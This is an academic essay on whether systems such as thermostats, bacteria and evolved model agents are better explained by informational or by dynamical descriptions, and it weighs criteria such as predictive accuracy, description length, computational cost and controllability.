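On Lewis's own analysis, roughly, a fragile thing has some intrinsic property such that, if the thing were struck and kept that property for long enough, the blow and the property would together cause it to break. This accounts for the sorcerer's glass but not the packed one, which keeps its structure throughout and still doesn't break. Choi and Gundersen instead defended the simple analysis by making the stimulus more specific. In their view, the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck,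 but is disposed to break when struck without packing. Making the stimulus more specific also creates a problem for the argument from context, discussed later.

Finks and masks are common, so nearly every disposition depends on circumstances to some extent. That dependence alone doesn't justify an informational description. When a glass in a padded box survives a blow, the padding has absorbed it, and a physicist can explain the glass's survival by how little force reaches it. The circuit breaker is a better candidate for an informational description, because it detects a current and then uses the energy of its own spring to open the circuit.

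### Sensitive words and sensitive systems

Philosophers also call words "context-sensitive". "Poisonous" usually means poisonous to humans, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but two vets may use it to mean poisonous to dogs. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, points out that what counts as fragile in aeronautics may not count as fragile in ordinary life. In these cases only the standard for applying the word changes. An aircraft part bends and cracks under the same loads whoever is talking about it.

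Here, a system is context-sensitive if its response to the same stimulus depends on other conditions. This dependence exists whether or not anyone describes the system. The conditions may be external, such as the presence of a predator, or internal, such as a memory.

### The argument and its sources

No single author seems to give the whole argument, but a reconstruction from several authors' work has four premises:

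1. In some systems, neither the force nor the energy of a stimulus determines the response, which depends on what else is the case.
2. These systems supply the energy for their own responses.
3. A purely physical account of them must list the response to each combination of stimulus and context.
4. An account of what the stimulus indicates covers all the combinations at once.

The conclusion is that an informational description is better for these systems.

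*On the Concept of Information and Its Role in Nature* (Roederer, 2003) gives the clearest support for the premises about force and energy. It compares satellites around a planet with insects around a light bulb. Gravity moves the satellites and depends only on masses and positions. An insect detects the light, analyses the pattern and beats its wings, using energy that doesn't come from the bulb. The satellites' orbits depend entirely on how they started, but the insects may end up circling in much the same way wherever they came from. Roederer calls the insects' interaction with the bulb information-based because a pattern triggers the response without powering it.

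Roederer applies this strictly. The asteroid Ida has a lumpy shape and a tiny moon, whose complicated orbit depends on how Ida's mass is distributed. Astronomers can work out the mass distribution from such an orbit, so the orbit and the distribution share mutual information. But each part of the asteroid simply pulls on the moon by gravity, so Roederer denies that information plays any role until an astronomer studies the orbit.

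Schulz's (2015) philosophy thesis, *Causation and the Objectification of Agency*, similarly distinguishes two kinds of input to an agent: free energy, which lets it maintain its unlikely structure, and informational feedback, which updates its model of the environment.

A house with a thermostat and a snowy mountainside both fit the premise about energy. With the numbers used earlier, the furnace produces 10 kilowatts from gas whenever it burns, far more than the heat that bends the metal strip. Similarly, a skier's weight can release an avalanche with far more energy than the skier provides, because the snow stores that energy by lying uphill. Whether the snow slides also depends on the context, such as whether there is a weak layer underneath. Roederer acknowledges that even in ordinary physics, the energy at the start of a causal chain and the energy at its end become less closely linked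 as the chain gets more complicated.

So the snow satisfies the first two premises but not the last. Skiers, explosives and warm afternoons can all start avalanches, but they do so by loading or weakening the snow, not because of anything they indicate, and a physical account covers them well.

Ellis and Kopel (2019), in *The Dynamical Emergence of Biology From Physics*, put the point about context in a general form. They hold that biological processes, unlike purely physical ones, follow rules like this:

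given context C, if T(X) then F1(Y), else F2(Z).

T is a test on variables X, and F1 and F2 are two things that may happen as a result, each with its own variables. For example, if blood sugar is too high, the body releases insulin. The test can combine many conditions with "and", "or" and "not". By contrast, a classical physical system under fixed constraints has only one possible outcome for each starting state.

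Ellis and Kopel think that large molecules make this branching possible. A nerve cell's membrane contains proteins called ion channels, which change shape with the voltage across the membrane. A channel lets ions through above a certain voltage and is shut below it, though real channels open somewhat gradually. Networks of such switches can carry out more complicated tests. It is often possible to understand what a network does without knowing how its parts do it, since many different arrangements of molecules would give the same result.

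Ellis and Kopel's example of the genetic code shows how loosely a response may depend on the physics of the stimulus. Cells read genetic material three letters at a time, and the letters GGU lead them to add the amino acid glycine to a protein, but many other codes are chemically possible. Theoretical biologists call the relation between letters and amino acids rate-independent, because a list of which goes with which contains no speeds. A warmer cell may build its proteins faster, but GGU still leads to glycine. An equation of motion, by contrast, is entirely about rates, which is a reason to expect the two kinds of description to be good for different things.

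### A signal that carries no information by itself

Measuring the information in a stimulus requires some care when the response depends on context. The conditional mutual information between a signal S and an action A, given a context C, is

I(S; A|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|S, C).

This is the number of bits by which learning the signal reduces uncertainty about the action, for someone who already knows the context.

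Many staircases have a light with one switch at the bottom and another at the top. Suppose the light is on when exactly one switch is up, so flipping either switch always changes the light. Logicians call this relation exclusive-or. Suppose also that each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The bottom switch can represent the signal, the top switch the context, and the light the action.

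Someone who sees that the bottom switch is up cannot tell whether the light is on, because the top switch is equally likely to be up or down. Their uncertainty about the light is 1 bit both before and after they look at the bottom switch, so the signal alone carries 0 bits about the action. If they already know that the top switch is down, looking at the bottom switch reduces their uncertainty from 1 bit to 0. The same is true if the top switch is up, except that each position of the bottom switch then means the opposite. The conditional mutual information is therefore 1 bit.

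An investigator who recorded only the bottom switch and the light might conclude that they weren't connected. In most real cases, ignoring the context hides less of the connection. A burglar alarm sounds if a door opens and the alarm is armed. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, knowing whether the door opens provides about 0.31 bits of information about whether the alarm sounds. For someone who already knows whether the alarm is armed, it provides 0.5 bits on average.

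An unlisted context can also look like noise. If the top switch is down 90% of the time, the position of the bottom switch correctly predicts the light 90% of the time, and it carries 0.53 bits. These are the same figures as for the crude temperature sensor described earlier. Someone who didn't know about the top switch could reasonably decide that the circuit was unreliable, although it works perfectly. Before treating a system's responses as random, then, it is worth checking whether they depend on something else. (Knowing the context can also reduce the information in a signal. The thermometers in two neighbouring gardens share information, but to someone who already knows the exact temperature in both gardens, neither thermometer indicates anything about the other.)

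The stair light supports only part of the argument. A wiring diagram covers all four combinations of switches, and explaining the light by what the bottom switch indicates would be odd. *How Physical Information Underlies Causation and the Emergence of Systems* (Farnsworth, 2025) separates three meanings of "information": physical pattern, statistical relations, and knowledge about things. Conditional mutual information measures statistical relations, which the light and its switches have, but nothing in the circuit has knowledge about anything. The circuit also has no semantic information in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense, since it would last just as long if people flipped the switches at random.

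### How a bacterium compares now with a moment ago

As it swims, the bacterium *E. coli* makes random turns called tumbles. It has receptors on its surface for chemicals called attractants, such as the amino acid serine. When more serine binds to the receptors, an enzyme inside the cell becomes less active and the cell tumbles less. Over the next several seconds, the cell attaches small chemical groups, called methyl groups, to the receptors. These restore the enzyme's activity, so the cell goes back to its usual rate of tumbling even if the serine is still there. When the level of serine falls, the cell tumbles more until it has removed some of the methyl groups. The number of methyl groups is therefore a kind of record of the recent serine level.

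A simplified rule, with invented numbers, shows the effect. Let c be the present level of attractant and m the remembered level, which gradually moves towards c. Suppose the cell tumbles m/c times per second on average. Three cells that are all at a level of 20 can then behave quite differently:

| Remembered level | Present level | Tumbles per second | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | The cell mostly keeps going |
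| 20 | 20 | 1 | The cell tumbles at its usual rate |
| 40 | 20 | 2 | The cell soon changes direction |

Neither the current serine level nor the energy released when serine binds determines what the cell does. Hydrogen ions flowing into the cell drive its swimming motors, and the cell maintains that flow with its own energy supply. So the premises about force and energy hold.

An informational description covers all three rows of the table. The difference between the present and the remembered level indicates whether the cell is heading towards more food, and the cell tends to keep going if it is. The same description covers a cell that swims from a level of 100 to 200, and it covers a range of chemicals. *E. coli* responds to the amino acids serine and aspartate and to several sugars, which bind to different proteins. It responds in the opposite way to repellents, tumbling more as their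 levels rise. A physical account needs a separate explanation of how each chemical binds. In an informational account, attractants tend to indicate a good place to be and repellents a bad one.

The informational description also accounts for mistakes. *E. coli* swims towards a modified form of aspartate that it cannot use as food. Ordinary aspartate can provide both of Schulz's inputs, because the cell can respond to it and also consume it. The modified form provides only a misleading signal. Someone could use the equations to predict that the cell will swim towards it, but not to identify this as a mistake.

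However, the bacterium's memory depends on reaction rates in a way that the genetic code does not. If its methyl groups changed a hundred times more slowly, it would compare the present level with the level several minutes earlier. It would have tumbled many times since then, so the comparison would indicate very little about its current direction. Explaining why the memory lasts for seconds therefore requires both an informational description of what the cell needs to detect and a dynamical description of how fast it swims and turns.

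### Adding the context to the state

The simplified rule for the bacterium fits in two short equations:

tumbles per second = m/c

dm/dt = (c − m)/τ,

where τ is roughly how long the memory takes to catch up. These equations cover every present level and every history of past levels, without a list. If the remembered level is one of the state variables, the same state and the same input always give the same rate of tumbling, and the context-sensitivity disappears.

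Ashby's investigator did the same thing by adding the pendulum's angular velocity to its angle, and Choi and Gundersen did it, in effect, by including the absence of packing in the stimulus. Including enough of the context in the description turns a context-sensitive disposition into an insensitive one. The premise that a physical account must list the cases one by one is therefore false as it stands.

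Many simple physical systems are context-sensitive until someone includes the context in their description. A nudge to fingers moving out of phase has different effects at different speeds, and Kelso's equation covers them all. The thermostat's response to a room at 20 °C depends on whether the furnace was already burning. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. A piece of iron in no magnetic field may likewise be magnetized in either direction, depending on the last strong field around it, but few people would conclude that iron needs an informational description.

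In *Dynamics in Action*, Juarrero (2000) makes context-sensitivity central to a dynamical theory. Context-free constraints make some states of a system's parts more likely than others, while context-sensitive constraints link the parts, so that what one does depends on what the others do. Juarrero finds context-sensitive constraints in catalysts, feedback loops and entrainment, where rhythms synchronise. None of these needs a mind or even a cell. But she brings in information to explain human action. In her view, behaviour counts as an action only if a mental state produces it because of what that state means. This suggests that even Juarrero doesn't think context-sensitivity alone is enough for an informational description.

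Ellis and Kopel consider a version of the objection, that someone could write any physical process as a set of branching rules. They reply that physical laws are not programs, and that Newton discovered a law of gravity, not an algorithm. They also say the standard equations of physics don't lead to branching rules, because the constraints on a living system change with time. They compare this with a pendulum whose string someone lengthens and shortens, so that its starting position and speed no longer determine its later position.

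This reply isn't convincing. The pendulum's future is open only because the description leaves out whatever is changing the string's length. If a motor changes it according to a fixed program, an investigator can include the motor and its program in the system, and the starting state then determines the motion again. In another version of the example, the string's length depends on radioactive decay, but that makes the motion random rather than context-dependent.

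### When a list has no short physical summary

A more careful version of the argument would say that a physical account needs a long list of cases only when no short physical rule covers them. Vetter argues that even the disposition to break when struck requires infinitely many conditionals, since a blow can have any force, and a glass that would break under one force may survive another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an electron, which would experience a different force at every distance from every possible charge. Coulomb's law covers these infinitely many cases with a single equation.

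Vetter's discussion of fragility also gives an example of a list that is hard to summarise. A fragile thing may break because someone hits it with a spoon, drops it, sings to it or moves it to a warmer room. If "fragile" means "would break if hit", then a glass that shatters when a soprano sings isn't showing its fragility. If it means "would break if hit, dropped, sung to or warmed", then a vase that survives a change of temperature seems not to be fragile.

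Dark clouds, a radio forecast and a neighbour who comes in wearing a wet coat may all lead a person to take an umbrella. The person sees the clouds and the neighbour but hears the forecast. All three indicate rain, but they share no obvious physical property that a forecast for yesterday lacks. If the person then learns that the neighbour had been washing a car, the wet coat no longer has any effect. An informational description predicts this behaviour without a separate rule for each case, and it also predicts what the person will do when they first receive a text message about rain.

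A cell's responses to many attractants are like this to a lesser degree, but the rule for a single attractant is not, because two equations summarize it very well. So the argument is much stronger for a system that responds to many kinds of stimulus than for one with a complicated response to a single kind.

### Whether economy is enough

Even the careful version may show only that an informational description is more economical. Someone who had every detail of the person's brain and surroundings, and unlimited time to calculate, could predict without mentioning rain when the person would take an umbrella. One common way to measure economy is to compare the lengths of the descriptions. Economy still matters, because nobody has every detail of a brain, so in practice the choice is often between an informational prediction and none. It may also be an objective fact that the shorter description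 works, as Dennett held about the intentional stance.

Ellis and Kopel make the stronger claim that the laws of physics make branching possible but don't determine which tests a living thing carries out or how it responds to the results. They use this to exclude changes between ice, water and steam, which also follow a branching rule based on temperature and pressure, because the physics of the substance fixes where the boundaries are. By contrast, evolution set the human body's target temperature at about 37 °C.

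This may not be a real difference. The physics of a particular ion channel determines the voltage at which it opens, just as the physics of water determines its freezing point. Physics doesn't determine which channels a cell contains, but it also doesn't determine how salty a lake is, and salt lowers the freezing point of water.

Ellis and Kopel's other requirement, that the branching must serve a function, is more helpful. They adopt an account of function from Mossio and colleagues. A part of a living system has a function if it helps to maintain the system's organization, if that organization in turn helps to produce and maintain the part, and if the system has parts that do different jobs. By this standard, pumping blood is a function of the heart but making a thumping sound isn't. The lump of iron and the snowy mountainside don't meet the standard, but the bacterium's receptors do, because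 they help the cell to find food and the cell makes them.

An informational description is useful when a system has a function that it can fulfil only by responding to things according to what they indicate. A thigh bone has the function of holding up the body, but we don't need an informational description to explain how it does so, because the forces on it and the stiffness of its material are enough. Context-sensitivity is often a sign that a system has a function of the first kind, because a single stimulus rarely indicates the same thing in all circumstances.

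If function is necessary, however, the argument still relies on goals. Swimming towards useless aspartate would then count as a mistake only if the cell's responses have a purpose, such as keeping it alive.

Artefacts are also a problem. Roederer excludes them because people plan them. A thermostat's metal strip does nothing to maintain the thermostat, and the thermostat doesn't produce the strip, so under Mossio and colleagues' account the strip has no function. People would normally say that their wanting a warm house gives it one. Similarly, the direction of the iron's magnetization on a cassette tape matters because a tape player converts it into music for someone to hear, so an informational description of the tape is much more useful than a list of magnetic fields.

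## One evolved agent analysed in both ways

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer complained that people often debate ideas such as dynamics without concrete examples. His example was a simulated agent that caught circles and avoided diamonds. In 2015, Beer and Paul Williams analysed a similar agent with a harder task, once with dynamical systems theory and once with information theory. This is probably the most direct comparison of the two kinds of description, because the agent, task and behaviour are the same in both.

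### The task and the agent

The agent moves from side to side while two objects of different sizes fall towards it, one after the other. It only watches the first, the cue. As Beer explains in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, it must catch the second, the probe, if it is smaller than the cue and avoid it if it is larger. Psychologists call this relational categorisation and have studied it in people, pigeons, rats and insects.

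The agent needs a context-sensitive disposition, because it should catch a medium-sized probe after a large cue and avoid the same probe after a small one. Suppose the cue has one of nine equally likely sizes, from 3 to 11, and the probe is equally likely to be one size larger or one size smaller. The cue alone carries 0 bits about whether the probe will be larger or smaller. The probe alone carries about 0.22 bits, because only the two smallest and two largest probe sizes can each follow just one cue size. Together, the cue and the probe carry the full 1 bit.

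The agent's nervous system is a small network of simulated neurons. Candadai and Izquierdo (2020), in *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, used networks of the same type, with three neurons each, on an adapted version of the task. Each neuron has a state y that changes according to

τ dy/dt = −y + (weighted outputs of the neurons) + (weighted input),

where τ determines how quickly the neuron responds. Its output is 1/(1 + e^−(y + θ)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as y increases, and the bias θ determines where the rise happens.

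Nobody chose the weights by hand. Beer and Williams used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. Candadai (2021), in *Information theoretic analysis of computational models*, describes the usual steps:

1. Start with a population of networks and score each one on the task.
2. Copy some of the parameters of high-scoring networks into low-scoring ones.
3. Make small random changes to the low-scoring networks.
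4. Repeat until a network does well enough.

The experimenter decides what counts as success but not how a network should achieve it, so agents that solve the falling-objects task about equally well can work in quite different ways. Some rely almost entirely on their neurons, while others make heavy use of their bodies and surroundings.

### When and where the agent has information

For the informational analysis, Beer and Williams measured the mutual information between each neuron's state and the sizes of the objects, which requires many trials. If a neuron's state one second into a trial differs reliably between large and small cues, it carries information about cue size at that moment. Repeating the calculation for every moment shows which neurons carry the information and when they gain and lose it.

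Beer and Williams traced information about the cue through the network as the cue fell, and identified where in the network that information remained at the end of this stage. They then followed it into the probe stage, where it combined with information about the probe to produce information about relative size. No neuron could have carried much information about relative size before the probe appeared.

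Candadai and Izquierdo's simpler networks show why the timing matters. They had no bodies and only had to output +1 for a larger probe and −1 for a smaller one. The cue lasted 5 units of time, followed by a delay of 10 units and then the probe. At first the stimulus was the only source of information about the cue, but the network soon had that information too and kept it throughout the delay.

Candadai and Izquierdo also tested 100 random networks that couldn't do the task. During the cue stage, these had as much information about the coming probe as the evolved networks did, because the cue indicates roughly how large the probe will be. The random networks tended to lose this information during the delay. The two groups had similar amounts on average over the whole task, so someone who calculated only the averages would have missed this important difference.

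Some of the falling-objects agents stored the cue's size in their position instead of in their neurons. They moved away from the cue by a distance that depended on its size, so their position indicated the size almost perfectly. According to Candadai, both Beer and Williams's study and an earlier one by Williams and colleagues found agents that did this.

An investigator who recorded only the neurons of such an agent might conclude that it had no memory of the cue. The memory appears only if the system includes the agent's position. Bechtel's test for representation requires a process that uses the information. The position seems to represent the cue's size under this test because the agent's later decision relies on it, but it would be odd to call this an internal representation.

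### How the agent's possible states divide

The dynamical analysis of the same agent starts from a state space with an axis for each neuron. Each trial traces one trajectory through this space. The trajectories form two bundles, one for trials where the agent catches the probe and one for trials where it avoids the probe. The goal is to explain why the bundles separate.

Early in the probe's fall, all the trajectories head towards a single attractor. This attractor is later replaced by two, a change called a bifurcation, and the "catch" trajectories head towards one while the "avoid" trajectories head towards the other. The cue matters because it affects the agent's state when the bifurcation happens.

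However, attractors are hard to define for an agent whose input never stops changing. The probe is falling and the agent is moving, so the neurons never have time to settle. Beer and Williams therefore used a quasistatic approximation. For each moment, they worked out where the neurons would settle if the sensory input at that moment stayed the same forever. They could then plot the path the neurons actually took against this series of snapshots.

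As an illustration with invented parameters, suppose a single neuron has τ = 1 and θ = −4 and feeds its output back to itself with a weight of 8. With no input, it has attractors at about 0.17 and 7.83, and it settles at the lower one if it starts below 4 and the higher one if it starts above 4. When the input exceeds about 1.07, the lower attractor disappears and the neuron settles at a high state wherever it starts.

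Suppose a large cue gives this neuron an input of 2 for a while and a small cue gives it an input of 0.5. If the neuron starts at the lower attractor, a large cue moves it to a high state and a small cue doesn't. After the cue has gone, the neuron settles at 7.83 if the cue was large and 0.17 if it was small. In dynamical terms, the cue has determined which of two attractors the neuron ends up at. In informational terms, the neuron has stored 1 bit about the cue, if large and small cues are equally common.

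### Linking the two analyses

Beer and Williams linked the analyses by comparing changes in the trajectories with changes in the information. Naftali Weinberger and Colin Allen discuss the result in *Static-dynamic hybridity in dynamical models of cognition*. One neuron has the most information about relative size when the "catch" and "avoid" trajectories are furthest apart. The bifurcation separates the trajectories, which explains why the information appears when it does.

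The single neuron above shows the same link. Trajectories that begin together and separate according to the cue create information about the cue, which is preserved as long as they stay apart. If two cues gave inputs of 2 and 3, the neuron would end up at 7.83 after either one. The trajectories would have merged, so the neuron's state would carry no information about which cue had occurred.

Weinberger and Allen think philosophers have mostly overlooked an important difference between the two analyses. A trajectory describes a single trial, but mutual information depends on how states vary across many trials, so it makes no sense to ask how many bits a neuron carried on one trial without considering the others. They conclude that the informational description is not just the dynamical one with some details left out.

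This seems right, but it's easy to overstate. Someone who had the equations and knew how often each object size occurred could simulate every trial and calculate every information measure, but nobody could recover the equations from those measures. The informational description does need the distribution of object sizes, which the equations for the agent's neurons don't contain.

Candadai and Izquierdo showed how much this distribution matters. In their original task, each cue had two possible probes. When they increased the number to nine, the networks had much less information about the probe during the cue stage, because the cue narrowed down the possibilities less. But the same networks still succeeded at the task without further training.

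The dynamical analysis is therefore better for predicting what the agent will do on a given trial, or what would happen if someone froze the probe halfway down. The informational analysis is better for finding which part of the agent retains information about the cue, and what an investigator could disable to make the agent lose that information.

The informational analysis can also reveal what different mechanisms have in common. Candadai describes models of the worm *C. elegans*, which steers according to changes in the salt concentration around it. Eduardo Izquierdo and colleagues evolved many neural networks for this task. The networks' parameters were sometimes very different, but the pattern of information flow was similar in all of them, which would not have been obvious from the equations for any one network.

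### Models that mix the static and the changing

Beer and Williams held the agent's sensory input constant to find attractors and then let the input vary, as van Gelder did with the engine's speed. Weinberger and Allen call such models hybrids of the static and the dynamic, and use them to answer one of van Gelder's arguments.

He held that the governor runs continuously, so any division of its operation into steps would be arbitrary. Their reply draws on another of Beer's studies.

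In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food. The pairing sometimes switched during an agent's life, so the agent had to notice its mistakes and relearn. The simplest successful agents had three neurons governed by continuous equations. When the researchers recorded the neurons' states only at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment, the states fell into a few distinct clusters. They could then summarise the agent as a finite state machine, a device that moves between a small number of separate states according to its inputs.

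Phattanasri and colleagues cautioned that the machine only summarised the circuit's normal operation, but they also described the circuit as implementing the machine. These descriptions seem to conflict, since a summary could divide the circuit in any convenient way. Weinberger and Allen think the division isn't arbitrary, because the machine's transitions match the circuit's movements from the region around one attractor towards another. Those attractors were already part of the dynamical model.

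I find this convincing as a reply to the argument from smoothness. Although the modeller chooses to hold the input constant, the number of attractors then depends on the circuit. The reply doesn't show that the governor computes, and Weinberger and Allen don't say that it does. With its load and steam pressure fixed, a working governor always heads back towards a single equilibrium, so a snapshot mainly shows how far it is from that equilibrium. If a lighter load and a hotter fire would speed up the engine by the same amount, the snapshot can't show which one did. A snapshot of the smell-learning agent, however, can indicate which smell currently goes with edible food.

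The governor is therefore a poor guide to what continuous systems in general can do. Beer has also moved away from broad claims about dynamics, and says in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the idea of a dynamical system is by itself too weak to be a scientific theory of anything.

### How far the example extends

Unlike anyone studying an animal, Beer and Williams knew their agent's equations exactly, could record every variable, and could run as many trials as they liked. Measuring information moment by moment takes enough trials to estimate a separate distribution for each moment, and biologists still struggle to record everything they need from a freely moving animal.

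An agent that moves affects what it senses, which makes the source of its information harder to identify. Candadai and Izquierdo's method for identifying that source assumes that influence between the network and its environment runs in only one direction. They left two-way influence, which is normal for animals, to future work.

*Counting with Cilia* says Beer and Williams's two analyses were compatible largely because they chose an agent whose behaviour was complex enough to be interesting but simple enough to analyse in detail. It might not be possible in practice to analyse a brain in both ways, even if both descriptions of it would be true. The statistician Cosma Shalizi is more sceptical of small models in general, and says in *Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that he becomes deeply suspicious when people claim to explain decision-making with a model that has eight dimensions and no noise.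 Brancazio and Meyer (2023) argue in *Minimal model explanations of cognition* that Beer's models can still be explanatory.

The agent has a good dynamical description and a good informational one, so the two kinds of description don't always exclude each other. This is the strongest conclusion the agent supports, and it holds whether or not the agent resembles a brain. But a single example doesn't establish how often a system has good descriptions of both kinds.

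The genetic algorithm rewarded agents for catching smaller probes and avoiding larger ones, so Beer and Williams knew from the start which responses were correct and didn't need either analysis to find out what the agent was for. If the algorithm had rewarded the opposite responses, this same agent would have had the same trajectories and the same information about relative size, but all the responses now counted as correct would have been wrong.

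## Criteria for choosing a description

Beer and Williams could analyse their agent in both informational and dynamical terms because it was small and they knew everything about it. Most investigators have to decide which description is worth the effort. They could judge a description by how accurately it predicts, how short it is, how much computing its predictions take, how much it helps someone change what the system does, or whether it still works in conditions nobody has observed.

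One of Mulhauser's examples is a Macintosh showing balls that bounce around its screen. Semiconductor physics explains why the computer's components change state reliably, and the software explains how values reach the display. But equations for elastic collisions probably best predict where a ball will go next, although nothing inside the computer is colliding. Mulhauser concluded that the right level of description depends on the question, and that no set of questions is privileged.

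### Predictive accuracy

Inaccuracy alone is enough to rule out some descriptions. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) compares everyday psychology with astrology. Both offer an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on astrological patterns, while people who predict each other from beliefs and desires do far better than chance.

When several descriptions work to some extent, however, choosing by accuracy alone favours the most detailed physical one. Dennett accepts that physical predictions are more accurate than predictions from a system's design, which are more accurate than predictions from its beliefs and desires. By this standard, a description of every air molecule in a room is better than a description of the room's temperature, even though nobody could use the molecular description.

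A description that fits past data can also predict badly. Mulhauser objected to van Gelder that infinitely many mathematical descriptions fit any finite set of measurements. For example, any hundred measurements taken at different times have a polynomial of degree 99 or less that passes exactly through them. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains that such a curve reproduces the random errors along with the pattern, so it usually predicts new points very badly.

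A wrong formula can fit data better than the one that generated the data. Grünwald describes a test of two formulas, Stevens's and Fechner's, that relate the physical intensity of a stimulus, such as a light, to how intense it seems. Researchers used Fechner's formula, with random noise, to generate many samples of four points, and then fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens's formula fitted better in 67% of cases because it is more flexible, even though both formulas have two adjustable numbers.

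### Brevity and the falling stone

One remedy is to count the length of a description against it. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen developed, does this. In its simplest form, the best hypothesis H for some data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number it takes to state the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis. If H gives the data a probability of P(D|H), the second part is −log₂ P(D|H) bits. A hypothesis that makes the data likely therefore saves bits, but only if it doesn't take too many bits to state.

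Suppose someone drops a stone and records its height at 100 evenly spaced moments, each time as a whole number from 0 to 1,023. Each height takes 10 bits, so the raw list takes 1,000 bits.

| Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Bits for the heights, given the hypothesis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (a raw list) | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The stone never moves upwards | A few | About 480 | About 480 |
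| The heights lie near a straight line | About 30 | About 800 | About 830 |
| The heights lie on a parabola | About 40 | Almost 0 | About 40 |
| The heights lie on a polynomial of degree 99 | At least 1,000 | Almost 0 | At least 1,000 |

The parabola has three coefficients, which take about 12 bits each, and a few more bits specify the type of curve. The best straight line is wrong by up to 128 units in either direction, so each correction takes about 8 bits. If every reading had a random error of −1, 0 or +1, the parabola would need about 160 more bits, but it would still give a much shorter description than the straight line.

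Orseau and colleagues pointed out that "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of the stone's path. If it means only that the stone never moves upwards, it rules out most lists of heights and saves about 520 bits. But the stone could still fall at a steady speed or pause halfway, so specifying its actual path takes the other 480 bits. Getting down to 40 bits would require adding that the stone "wants" to fall with constant acceleration, which is the Newtonian description restated as a desire.

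Dennett uses a similar test for whether a pattern is real. His example is a picture of 900 dots that form black bars, with some dots changed at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If 10% of the dots are changed, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes a little over 420 bits. On this view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the raw data, whether or not anyone has found that description. "The stone never moves upwards" passes this test too, so we can't choose between it and the parabola by this test alone.

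Grünwald defends MDL as a strategy for learning from limited data. It doesn't require the world to be simple. If the true curve is an exponential and the candidates are polynomials, MDL will pick a simple polynomial when there are few points and more complicated ones as points accumulate, and these will get closer to the exponential.

Researchers still debate whether this kind of reasoning works for large neural networks, which can have enough capacity to memorise their training data and yet do well on new data. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) encoded each batch of training labels using a network trained only on the earlier batches. They counted how many more bits this took than encoding all the labels with the finished network. On two image datasets, this difference correlated at 0.9 or higher with the gap between the network's performance on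 training data and on new data. So description length does seem to matter for these networks, if it is measured suitably.

Mulhauser's other objection is that nobody can determine, in general, how short a description could be, because no program can find the shortest program for every set of data. Practical versions of MDL therefore search a limited class of descriptions, such as polynomials, and miss any regularity outside it. For example, a search among polynomials wouldn't reveal that a short program can generate the digits of π. Mulhauser allowed that brevity still excludes some contrived descriptions. But someone who says that a system has no short physical description usually means that nobody has found one. A bacterium's responses, for instance, seemed to require a long list until two equations replaced it.

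The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Grünwald notes that the shortest programs for the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data are. That difference hardly matters for a very long record, but it can decide the result for a short one. For example, a built-in command for "pursue this goal" would make goal-based descriptions shorter, and one evening's record of a thermostat might be too short to offset that advantage. Later versions of MDL remove much of this arbitrariness for families of formulas with adjustable numbers, but it is less clear how to use them to compare an equation with a goal.

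Making a record shorter doesn't always make it more useful. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, contrast Kepler, who condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws, with an imaginary stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. Both save space, but only Kepler's laws help predict where the planets will be next year. In their view, understanding a subject requires a model of how its parts depend on each other, and compression is a by-product of having one.

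### The cost of working out a prediction

A short and perfectly accurate description can take a lot of computation to use. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and any other cell goes off. This rule fully determines how the grid changes. Some patterns on the grid work as a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. Someone could predict the computer's next move by using the rule to calculate the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, but it would be much easier to work out which chess move is best and predict that one.

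The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rule predicts every cell and the chess description predicts only the move. But someone who wants only the move doesn't need the rest. The choice between these descriptions therefore depends on what the person wants to predict and how much computing they can do.

The amount of computation needed also depends on who is doing it. Dennett notes that a computer's "random" numbers usually come from a short program. Anyone who has the program can predict them easily, but they look patternless to almost everyone else. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Under this measure, the same data can count as random for one observer and structured for another.

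Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a high rate of error. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but must work much harder on each bet. Both can get rich, and Jones may do as well as Brown by placing more bets.

Predictions that require little calculation are a poor choice when errors are dangerous. "The thermostat will keep the house near 20 °C" requires no calculation and is correct on almost every night, but it fails without warning on the rare night that is too cold for the furnace.

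### Levin's persuadability

People often want to change what a system does as well as predict it. The biologist Michael Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, proposes using experiments to determine which tools suit a system. The best tools give the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge.

Levin calls the resulting scale an axis of persuadability. Mechanical clocks are at one end, since people can change them only by altering the hardware. Simple circuits that hold a variable steady, such as thermostats, come next, and people can control them by changing the target value. Animals are further along, since they respond to training. Humans are at the far end, since a rational argument can radically change their behaviour.

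Researchers have trained pigeons to distinguish videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. A trainer needs to know almost nothing about the pigeon's brain, because the pigeon's own learning makes the necessary changes there. It is far beyond current technology to get the same result by reading the pigeon's visual neurons, classifying the video, and stimulating other neurons to make the bird walk to the right button. By contrast, Levin sees no reason to say that a thermos flask "knows" whether to keep its contents hot or cold. No theory of what a thermos knows explains it better than thermodynamics does, or helps anyone build a better flask.

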